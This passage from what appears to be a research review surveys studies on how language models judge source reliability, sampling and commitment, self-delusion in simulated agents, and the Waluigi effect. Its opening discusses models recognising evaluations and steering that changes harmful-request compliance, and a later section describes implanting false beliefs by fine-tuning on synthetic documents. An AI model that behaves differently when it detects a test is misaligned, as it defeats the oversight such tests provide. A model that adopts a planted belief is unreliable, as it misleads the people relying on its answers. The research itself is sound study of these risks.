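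Benchmarks also have a recognisable format, which could explain much of this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify ordinary chat transcripts as tests or real requests. The best model reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. They then varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best AUC fell to 0.62, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.64 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Llama correctly classified over 90% of the tests in benchmark format but almost none of the real requests in that format. It is reasonable for a model to rely on format if it has nearly always seen format and purpose go together, but it is then recognising the type of document and not its purpose.

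Rewording the prompts affected the models' answers more than their activations. On another set of questions, rewording lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy from 58% to 34%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98. The probe may have relied on subject matter, which stays the same when the wording changes. Nayan and colleagues also ran a small trial with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a one-billion-parameter model, the features it found seemed to respond to formatting rather than to whether the prompt was a test.

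Researchers disagree about the effect of model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on 15 models and found that test recognition grew with size, following a power law. Nayan and colleagues, who asked the models instead, found that a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the AUC, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17. Larger models may encode the difference between tests and other prompts better without being much better at reporting it. Manek (2026) reports in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* that the depth at which models represent this difference changes with size, so comparisons between sizes also depend on which layers researchers probe.

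How a model uses this information is even less clear. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points and steering towards real use lowered it, while random directions had no such effect. Yet across 35 models, saying in the prompt that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, and saying that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. If the steering direction represented the belief that a prompt is a test, steering towards it should also have lowered compliance. The direction probably contains something else as well, such as the style of benchmark questions.

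## How models learn which sources to trust

Reliability is what matters most about a source to anyone who relies on a model's answers, and knowing it also helps a model predict text. To predict posts on a conspiracy forum, a model has to learn what people there claim. Those claims help it predict an encyclopedia only if they are true, or at least if the encyclopedia's writers believe them. A model can therefore predict text better if it learns which sources agree with the rest of its training data.

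Bayes' rule determines how much a claim should count. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability r, and is equally likely to err in either direction. When it makes a claim, the log odds that the claim is true change by

log [r / (1 − r)]

A source that is right seven times in eight adds 2.8 bits of evidence for a claim, one that is right 60% of the time adds 0.6, and one that is right half the time adds nothing. Evidence from independent sources adds up, but a source that repeats itself provides no new evidence.

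A claim can appear in a training document, which changes the model's weights, or in a prompt, which does not. Researchers have studied the two cases separately.

### Random tags as sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, invented two sources that differed only in reliability. They gave random aliases to 4,000 famous people and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source and the rest means that xyz is Cleopatra. The tags were random, so the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining.

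They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model, in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. For aliases defined under one tag, the answers always fitted the person named (xyz was a queen). For aliases defined under the other tag, they never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases under both tags, without any questions.

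When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately about those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later documents, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning.

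They describe the effect as small but significant over 20 runs with different tags and aliases. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. It vanished when the tags did not predict accuracy in the first stage. When the tags predicted accuracy about 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training answers contradicted the wrong definitions.

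One result does not fit the others. On the direct question about names, the model did better with definitions under a third tag, which it had never seen, than with those under the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, though the reliable tag gave better results when they combined the two stages into one.

They discuss two mechanisms. One involves gradients, the directions in which training changes the weights to better predict each example. If a definition's gradient points the same way as those of the questions about it, learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, these gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, even for aliases the model had not yet seen. Training on small batches is known to favour such alignment, and the effect weakened with larger batches. But larger batches also made the model less accurate overall,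 so this is weak evidence about the cause.

The other possibility is that the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and learns to retrieve only the useful ones. A probe of the model's activations during a question could not identify which tag had introduced the alias, so the model probably does not recall the tag and then decide whether to use the definition. It could still retrieve definitions only from where it stores reliable ones.

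*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes this behaviour as inference, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains which statements agree with the rest of the training data. This explanation is compatible with either mechanism.

Berglund and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, in *Taken out of context* (2023). Two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model what each of the remaining 20 did.

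| Share of the 40 chatbots on which TechNews was right | Answers that matched TechNews on the other 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

If TechNews is right 75% of the time, the best strategy is to always choose its version, and the model came close to doing so. However, this task only required the model to recall a description. In the same paper's other experiments, models did much worse when they had to act on one, for instance by answering in German because a document said that the chatbot does. Early attempts to combine that harder task with source reliability were inconclusive.

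Newer work suggests that ordinary signs of credibility matter less than these tags. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how to implant false facts by fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents. Claude rewrote the documents to look more or less credible, changing as little else as possible. The paper found that this barely affected what the model came to believe, but that stating the false facts more directly and consistently made the model much more likely to believe them.

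The two findings may be compatible. A tag in the earlier experiment predicted accuracy perfectly, whereas a respectable institution's name is a weaker clue. The implanted documents also supported one another. Ten independent sources that are each right 60% of the time would together give odds of almost 58 to 1 in favor of a claim they all made, so even a reader who gave each document little weight could end up convinced. Researchers could test whether models use credibility in this setting by making credible and dubious documents contradict each other.

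### How junk data displaces useful facts

A model also has limited room for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They drew the attributes at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

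They then made seven eighths of the training text "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people. Most of these people never appeared in the text, so the model couldn't learn about them. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the model stored only about a twentieth as much information from them as it had without junk. Longer training reduced the gap. Compared with 100 exposures without junk, the model stored a third as much after 300 exposures and about 77% as much after 1,000.

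Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography cut the twentyfold loss in storage capacity to a twofold one. By these figures, a model with 100 million parameters would store roughly 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. With 300 exposures, the loss disappeared. The training included no explanation of what the token meant. Useful and junk biographies look alike, so without the token the model presumably could not distinguish the ones worth memorising.

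This supports the suggestion that labels such as MeCo's web addresses help a model give more weight to useful sources. But the junk was not false, so the experiment does not show that a model learns to disbelieve anything. Junk made up of biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated very often, did no harm. The token therefore marked facts that would come up again, and a popular falsehood would come up again too.

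### The truthful persona

Real authors are rarely marked by a token, and most are reliable about only some subjects. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group together authors who tend to be truthful, using features their texts share, such as formality or agreement about certain facts. In their theory, each author is drawn from such a group, called a persona, and each text from an author. A model that recognised the truthful persona in a text could predict truthful statements on subjects the text's author had never discussed.

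One test of the idea used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. A probe read the model's activations at the end of each question and predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and false negatives, was about 65%. This was better than guessing, both overall and within five of the six largest question categories, so the probe was not just detecting the topic.

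Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful or untruthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. As a control, they fine-tuned it on ordinary trivia.

| Truthful answers (%) | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| Truthful answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
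| Untruthful answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24 | 15 | 45 |

Training on a fifth of the questions matched the effect of training on the full set, which suggests that fine-tuning selected a way of answering that the model already had. But on the separate set of misconceptions, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so only the drop after untruthful fine-tuning is clear.

To find out when truthfulness generalises, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations by invented authors. Each arithmetic symbol had a true meaning and a false one. For example, applying a symbol to 3 and 2 might correctly give 5, while authors who misunderstood the symbol would write 1. In one version of the data, some authors were mostly right about every symbol and others mostly wrong. In the other, each author was right about a different set of symbols, so there was no generally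 truthful group.

The researchers then looked at authors whose equations had never included a fourth symbol. When the data had a truthful group, the model predicted that an author who was right about the other three symbols would be right about the fourth. Without such a group, it predicted that the most truthful author would be wrong, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that symbol. Using probes, the researchers also found both the true and the false answer in the model's activations, whichever kind of author the equation named. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one.

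The persona may track the style of truthful text instead of its truth. Joshi and colleagues accept that they have shown only that some shared features exist, and that these might be superficial. They suggest that the activations at the end of a question probably reflect its style or a false assumption in it. They also note that a model could simply learn to answer "no", which is often right in TruthfulQA. But they argue that the features must be at least somewhat meaningful, because truthfulness carried over to new subjects.

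The arithmetic experiment is a better reply because each author in it had a name but no style, so the model could group authors only by what they got right. It shows that a network can learn a truthful persona from agreement between sources, but not that large models do so when style is easier to use. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, argues that models have to rely mainly on superficial style to tell sources apart, because they usually train on documents without labels of origin. To separate the effects of style and truth, researchers need texts whose style doesn't match their accuracy.

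### Source types and repetition in prompts

When a prompt contains conflicting claims, a chatbot has to choose between them as it answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each was attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer, and showed the tables in both orders to cancel out any preference for position.

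Overall, the models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Models' answers to direct questions about credibility did not always match these choices. Schuster and colleagues asked each model which of two sources was more credible, across 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's answers favoured the same source as its choices, and more strongly, but in 38 they significantly favoured the other source.

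Repetition could overturn the ranking. The researchers paired a government agency's table with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 |

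With two tables, every model preferred the social media claim. With one table that named both users, the models still preferred the government. This is almost the reverse of Bayes' rule, under which a second independent witness should count equally whether or not the table appears twice, and repeating the same user's table should add nothing. Attention to repeated text, such as copying by induction heads, might explain this, but Schuster and colleagues did not examine the models' activations.

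Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the fine-tuning cut the effect of repetition by 78 to 79%, even for types of source that were not in the fine-tuning data.

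The study does not assume that governments are always right. It cites a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. Because the study used invented sources and equally plausible facts, the models could judge only by the type of source.

### Impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, created the kind of text needed to address the style objection, with respectable presentation but impossible numbers. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, described a sensible method and reported either valid or impossible statistics. In one case, the analyst gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03% for a sample of 2,400 customers. The correct interval would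 be more than 50 times as wide.

The models then gave their own estimate, ŷ. If a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the others, the analyst's influence is

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

The score is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst. When the analyst was alone in disagreeing, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 showed the largest difference, scoring 0.58 with valid statistics and 0.48 with impossible ones. Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Jargon from the wrong field had very little influence, so the models did not accept everything that sounded technical.

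All six models identified the flawed interval at least 95% of the time when asked to review the claim by itself. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect false statistics but don't do so when they combine sources. Their results for individual scenarios support a more limited conclusion. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would mean equal weight. In the disease scenario, the impossible statistic was a correlation of 0.97, which is higher than the accuracy of the measurements allows.

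| Analyst's share of influence (%) | Customers: no statistics | Customers: valid | Customers: impossible | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 74 | 75 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 66 | 44 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 62 | 46 | 61 | 69 | 76 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35 | 65 | 51 | 74 | 90 | 95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 48 | 43 | 51 | 62 | 68 |
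| Qwen 32B | 33 | 44 | 40 | 55 | 63 | 65 |

In the customer scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave impossible statistics no more weight than missing ones, as a careful reader would. In the disease scenario, all six models gave the impossible correlation more weight than the valid one, although five of them identified the flaw in at least 75% of separate reviews. A higher correlation looks like better evidence to anyone who does not check whether it is possible. In the marketing scenario, no model spotted the flaw in more than 23% of reviews, so the flawed evidence influenced them mostly because they lacked the knowledge to recognize the flaw.

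Some models noticed the problem and followed the analyst anyway. Sonnet called one interval suspiciously narrow, then decided to give the analyst significant weight. Telling models exactly which checks to perform made several of them more sceptical, but they also trusted valid statistics less. GPT-5.4 came closest to distinguishing impossible statistics from valid ones, with influence falling by 0.22 for the impossible ones and 0.04 for the valid ones.

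Probes on Qwen and OLMo gave similar results. A probe that distinguished a sensible method from misplaced jargon in one scenario also worked in the others, with an AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for impossible numbers also worked across scenarios when the input was the claim alone, but was near chance when the input was the whole conversation. The activations might still contain the information in a form specific to each scenario. Pradhan and Goley suggest that training text does little to train models to check numbers, because published statistics are almost always consistent and a professional style is usually a sign of quality.

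### Recognising the reliable source and using it

In these two studies, models had to judge reliability from a source's type or the way it wrote. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) instead gave 13 models each source's track record. Two observers gave conflicting reports, for example about where an object was. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which report the model supported. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else.

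If nothing else favours either report, the odds are seven to one that the observer with the better record is right. A model that always picks the more probable answer should therefore change its choice in every scenario when the records are swapped, a swap effect of 100 percentage points. The table shows results for eight models that could almost always identify the better record.

| | Identifies the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of changing the order of the text (points) |
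|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 88 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99 | 33 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100 | 4 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 1 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 0 | 8 |

A model can evidently identify the more reliable source without using that information. Samanta and colleagues similarly found that models identified a film viewer's type but did not use it to predict ratings. Qwen3.5-27B relied far more on the order of the reports than on the observers' records. GPT-5.4 made little use of the records but responded strongly to whether the reports came from separate pieces of evidence.

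The results on repetition differ from those of Schuster and colleagues. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points, and having a second person pass on the same evidence changed them by 6. A second person with separate evidence changed them by 59 more, so this model distinguished independent support from repetition. The results could differ because this model is newer than the Qwen models Schuster and colleagues tested, or because the scenarios stated where each report came from, whereas the repeated tables did not.

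Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could make models use the records. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the swap effect from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Presenting the facts as a structured list and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to about 65 points in both. These changes added no new evidence, so the two models had needed instructions to use what they could already identify. The same changes barely affected how a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the records, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports came from separate evidence.

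## How sampling settles on one source when the prompt is ambiguous

When a model generates text, its own words become evidence about the source, unlike in the experiments on reliability, where someone else had written all the evidence. If a prompt leaves two sources about equally plausible, a few sampled words can make one more probable than the other. Commitment is the point at which the generated text has made one source far more probable than the rest.

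### Sampling words and sampling sources

Suppose a model's predictions follow the mixture formula exactly, and the software samples two words, y₁ and y₂, after the prompt x. The model averages the sources' predictions to get the probabilities for y₁. Once it has y₁, it updates each source's weight by Bayes' rule and averages again for y₂. The probability of getting this particular pair is

p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y₁ | x, s) · p(y₂ | x, y₁, s)

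The two sides are equal because the updated weight of source s is p(s | x) · p(y₁ | x, s) / p(y₁ | x), and its denominator cancels the first factor on the left. The right-hand side is the probability of getting the same two words by drawing one source from the posterior and sampling both words from it. The same cancellation happens at every later word, so sampling word by word from the mixture produces any given text with the same probability as drawing one source and sampling the whole text from it.

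For example, suppose "The old house was" comes from either a local history or a ghost story, and only two words can follow.

| | Local history | Ghost story | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the next word | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Probability of "built" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Probability of "empty" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Weight after "built" | 0.92 | 0.08 | |
| Weight after "empty" | 0.25 | 0.75 | |

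The history's average weight after the next word is 0.52 × 0.923 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.6, as the martingale property requires. But in each run the weight moves to either 0.923 or 0.25. If every later choice were between two words with these same probabilities, three to five words would typically bring one source's weight above 0.99. About 60% of the runs would end up as local histories and 40% as ghost stories. Most words in real prose are weaker evidence of their source, so it usually takes more words to settle on one.

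Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* that a model which predicts each next item correctly also generates whole futures with the right probabilities, even if nobody has named the possible sources. They use two coins to explain why whole futures matter. One coin is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, though nobody knows which. The first toss is fifty-fifty for both, but the second coin's first toss shows how every later toss will land. Similarly, next-word probabilities can't show whether a model is unsure about the source or sure of a source that could write several things. Sampling many long continuations can help distinguish the two cases.

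### What temperature does to the mixture

The equivalence holds only if the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, which requires a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures make the more likely word even more likely. In the example, they change the first word's probabilities as follows.

| Temperature | Chance of "built" | Average weight of the local history afterwards |
|---|---|---|
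| 1 | 52% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.71 |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0.92 |

Greedy decoding always picks "built", which further raises the probability of the local history's most likely next word. Every run becomes a local history, even though the model gave the ghost story a weight of 0.4.

The most likely words don't always come from the most probable source. Suppose a source with a probability of 0.6 has ten equally likely opening words, so each has an overall probability of 0.06. Another source, with a probability of 0.4, always opens with the same word, which the first source never uses. Greedy decoding then picks the less probable source every time, because its wording is more predictable.

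Some decoding rules also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which can remove a source completely. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked two open models yes-or-no questions about records in their prompts. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B. In the other cases, the false answer could never appear, even if the model had given it some probability.

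### Whether a model chooses in advance

Since both ways of sampling produce the same texts equally often, a finished text cannot show whether the model settled on a source at the start. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue, without reporting measurements, that the model does not. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and finally names one that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's role the same way, as a set of possible characters that each reply narrows down.

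Shkolnikov points out that if the weights are fixed, a model's internal state depends only on the text so far. Suppose every run of a guessing game begins with the same request to choose a number secretly and the same reply, "DONE". Every run is then in the same state, so that state can't hold a 3 in one run and an 8 in another. Any difference between runs must arise later, when the software samples the answer. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating the later answer as a report of an earlier choice.

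In the experiment, the two models had to choose secretly from ten numbered options, and their later answers were spread across all ten. If a model had silently settled on the same option in every run, its answers would have concentrated on that option. The models could keep to a choice once the text contained it. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When the software sampled a choice and left it in the text, later answers followed it about 99% of the time.

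Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on a similar game. The prompt asked the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and included a reply confirming that it had done so. In separate runs, the researchers then asked whether the number was 1, 2 and so on, repeating each question 200 times. If a player has chosen a number and answers honestly, the probabilities of a "yes" to each question must add up to one. Seven models said no to every number, so their totals were zero. Llama-3.1-8B's total was 0.98. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.09, mainly because it said yes to 7 about 60% of the time. Its total rose to 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and fell to 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

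Huang and colleagues conclude that the models never commit to a number, which is probably right, but the totals can't show it. A model that exactly mixed honest players' answers without choosing a number would say yes to each number as often as honest players choose it, so its probabilities of saying yes would also add up to one. A total of zero shows that the model's answers do not match those of honest players. Each guess is more likely to be wrong than right, so a model whose probabilities are too extreme will always say no, much as it would under greedy decoding.

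In another of their games, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games and GPT-4o in 173. An exact mixture of consistent players would never contradict itself, because each answer rules out the objects that don't fit. But not choosing an object early explains only part of the failure. When the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games.

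Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could remedy this by recording its chosen object in notes hidden from the user. Huang and colleagues tested models on a number trick adapted from stage magic. The models had to imagine four numbers and follow a series of shuffles, after which two numbers should match. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, succeeded in 4 of 150 trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, succeeded in all 150. R1 could have invented the four numbers at the end and worked through the shuffles then, so its success shows that written notes help, but not that it had chosen any numbers earlier.

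### Commitment before the answer is visible

A model's preference can nevertheless become stable well before a reader can see it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B work through simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and give its verdict on the last line. At each token before the verdict, they calculated

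δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

from the probabilities the model would give to each answer at that point. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which its eventual answer was at least 7.4 times as probable as the other and remained the favourite from then on. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the type of question. In eight cases the model settled early on a wrong answer, so δ tracks what the model will write, whether or not it is true.

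This is consistent with the argument about secret choices. The numbers in the prompt already fixed the correct answer, so the model was working it out rather than choosing freely among several that fitted. The software also used greedy decoding, so every run of the same question would have gone the same way. Still, the experiment suggests that a model could commit to a source before a reader would notice. For instance, an odd turn of phrase might make a parody almost certain a sentence before the first joke. To test this, researchers would need to apply the same measurement to sampled text, using prompts that fit several sources. Zhang and colleagues leave this for future work.

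### Prompts that mix several tasks

Researchers can create an ambiguous prompt by mixing examples of different tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3 70B eighty solved additions in random order, with twenty answers each in digits, English words, French words and Spanish words. For the next sum, 91 + 83, the model assigned a probability of 0.52 to the answer in digits and between 0.11 and 0.22 to the answer in each of the three languages. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also divided their probability between tasks, but the tasks that received the most probability differed between models.

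The researchers then trained a small transformer to copy one character from a string of eight. Within each training prompt, every example copied the character at the same position, so the model never saw two tasks in one prompt. When a test prompt mixed examples of two positions, the model's output probabilities roughly matched the proportion of examples for each.

Xiong and colleagues see this as support for the mixture formula, which they call an over-simplification but a useful one. The results do support the idea that a model averages the predictions of several tasks, but its weights differ from those Bayes' rule would give a reader who expects one task per document. Suppose each task produces its own answer 99% of the time and the other task's answer 1% of the time. With twelve examples of one task and eight of the other, the odds in favour of the first are 99⁴, or about 96 million to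 one. A model that gives the first task a weight of about 0.6 behaves more like a reader who expects the document to keep switching between tasks. That is a reasonable way to read such a prompt, but the small transformer was not trained on any documents that switch tasks, and it may simply have averaged over the examples.

The activations of Llama-3 8B also showed a mixture. The task vectors for mixed prompts lay between those for the separate tasks, at positions that reflected each task's share of the examples. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors made the model divide its probability between the two tasks, but the model also gave irrelevant answers more probability than it did after a mixed prompt, so averaging can't be the whole mechanism. In the Qwen-1.5 family, larger models generally ranked more of the tasks' correct answers among their most probable outputs, and their probabilities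 were closer to the proportions in the prompt.

The mixture does not last once the model starts writing. Xiong and colleagues report that after the first token of an answer, the model tends to continue with a single task. They call this "generation collapse" and mention it as a limitation of their work without giving measurements, but the mixture formula predicts it. Once a model has written the first word of a sum in French, the Spanish answer is no longer a plausible continuation. The collapse probably applies only to that one answer. If a new sum followed, the finished answer would be one of eighty-one examples, so the model would probably divide its probability between the languages again.

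### When a model's own words mislead it

A model can safely use its own words as evidence about the source if nothing outside the text makes one source correct. For example, a model that drifts into a ghost story has made no mistake. But if the model is inferring a real fact, such as who wrote the prompt, its own words can lead it to the wrong answer.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a simple game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. When predicting the expert, the model correctly gives each box a probability of one half and, once the expert has opened one, expects a prize. If the model plays the game itself, it picks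 a box at random and then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. It therefore gives a prize a probability of one, although it finds a frog half the time.

If θ is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is what happens next, the correct update after watching an expert is

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

After one's own action, the correct update leaves out the middle factor:

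p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

The expert's action is evidence about θ because it depended on θ. The model chose its own action without knowing θ, so it can learn about θ only from that action's result.

Ortega and colleagues compared the two updates on a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%, and the expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each update. With the first update, two runs mostly used a wrong arm, and one of them pulled the same wrong arm 19 times. With the second, all three runs were mostly using the best arm by the end.

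The expert's habits explain why the first update can get stuck. When the expert pulls an arm, the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1, or six. A loss multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third. A model that treats its own pulls as the expert's therefore doubles the odds in favour of an arm every time it pulls that arm and loses.

A language model can make the same mistake about facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses "Maxwell" when it has to discuss a research paper without knowing who wrote it. Because people who name an author usually know who it is, the model then treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeats and elaborates the claim. Ortega and colleagues expect such errors to be small if the rest of the text reveals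 the hidden fact and large otherwise.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different form of training to prevent these errors. The model acts, and the expert then shows what it would have done in the same position. The training penalty depends on the expert's action, but the game continues from the model's. Ordinary records can't provide this, because they show only what happened after the expert's choices. Ortega and colleagues also warn that training a model on its own unchecked text would only confirm its errors.

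Douglas and colleagues found that a model can also improve without an expert if it is trained on the outcomes of its own actions. In their test, they trained a small transformer to open a padlock with 15 switches, using games played by experts who knew the code. Ten digits of the code were always the same, but the other five changed from game to game, so the model had no way to predict them. It still predicted that its guesses would open the lock, as the experts' choices always had. The researchers then trained it on its own games, labelling those in which it had not found the code as failures. This made its confidence more accurate, and the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure of delusion. It found the code about as often as before, 17% of the time compared with 16%.

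They also describe a mistake about the source itself. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model trained on players who choose at random is prompted to imitate a player who will win. It should start with a diamond, because it will then play the other two. But it starts with a heart two times in three, because two-thirds of the random players who won started that way. The model predicts its own future moves as if a less capable player would make them. Training the model further on its own games should reduce this error too. In noughts and crosses, a model told that it would win had an average score of 0.71 when it moved first, which rose to 0.83 after two rounds of such training.

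Douglas and colleagues suggest that post-training may reduce both errors in chatbots, because it also trains a model on its own outputs. They did not test any full-sized language models.

### The Waluigi effect

Nardo's much-discussed essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) claims that a well-behaved character tends to collapse into its opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. The essay makes two claims, and the evidence bears on them differently.

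Nardo argues that training or prompting a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, because rules usually appear where people break them. For example, a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that members have been discussing them. A character who insists he hates croissants may also belong to a story in which he secretly loves them. This is ordinary inference from a prompt, since a rule can be evidence for a source that breaks it, depending on how often the two occur together in the training data.

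Nardo also claims that a long conversation will eventually turn the good character into the villain. A villain can pretend to be polite, so polite behavior never rules the villain out, but a single outburst permanently rules out the good character. Nardo concludes that the villain is a state the model tends to fall into and cannot leave.

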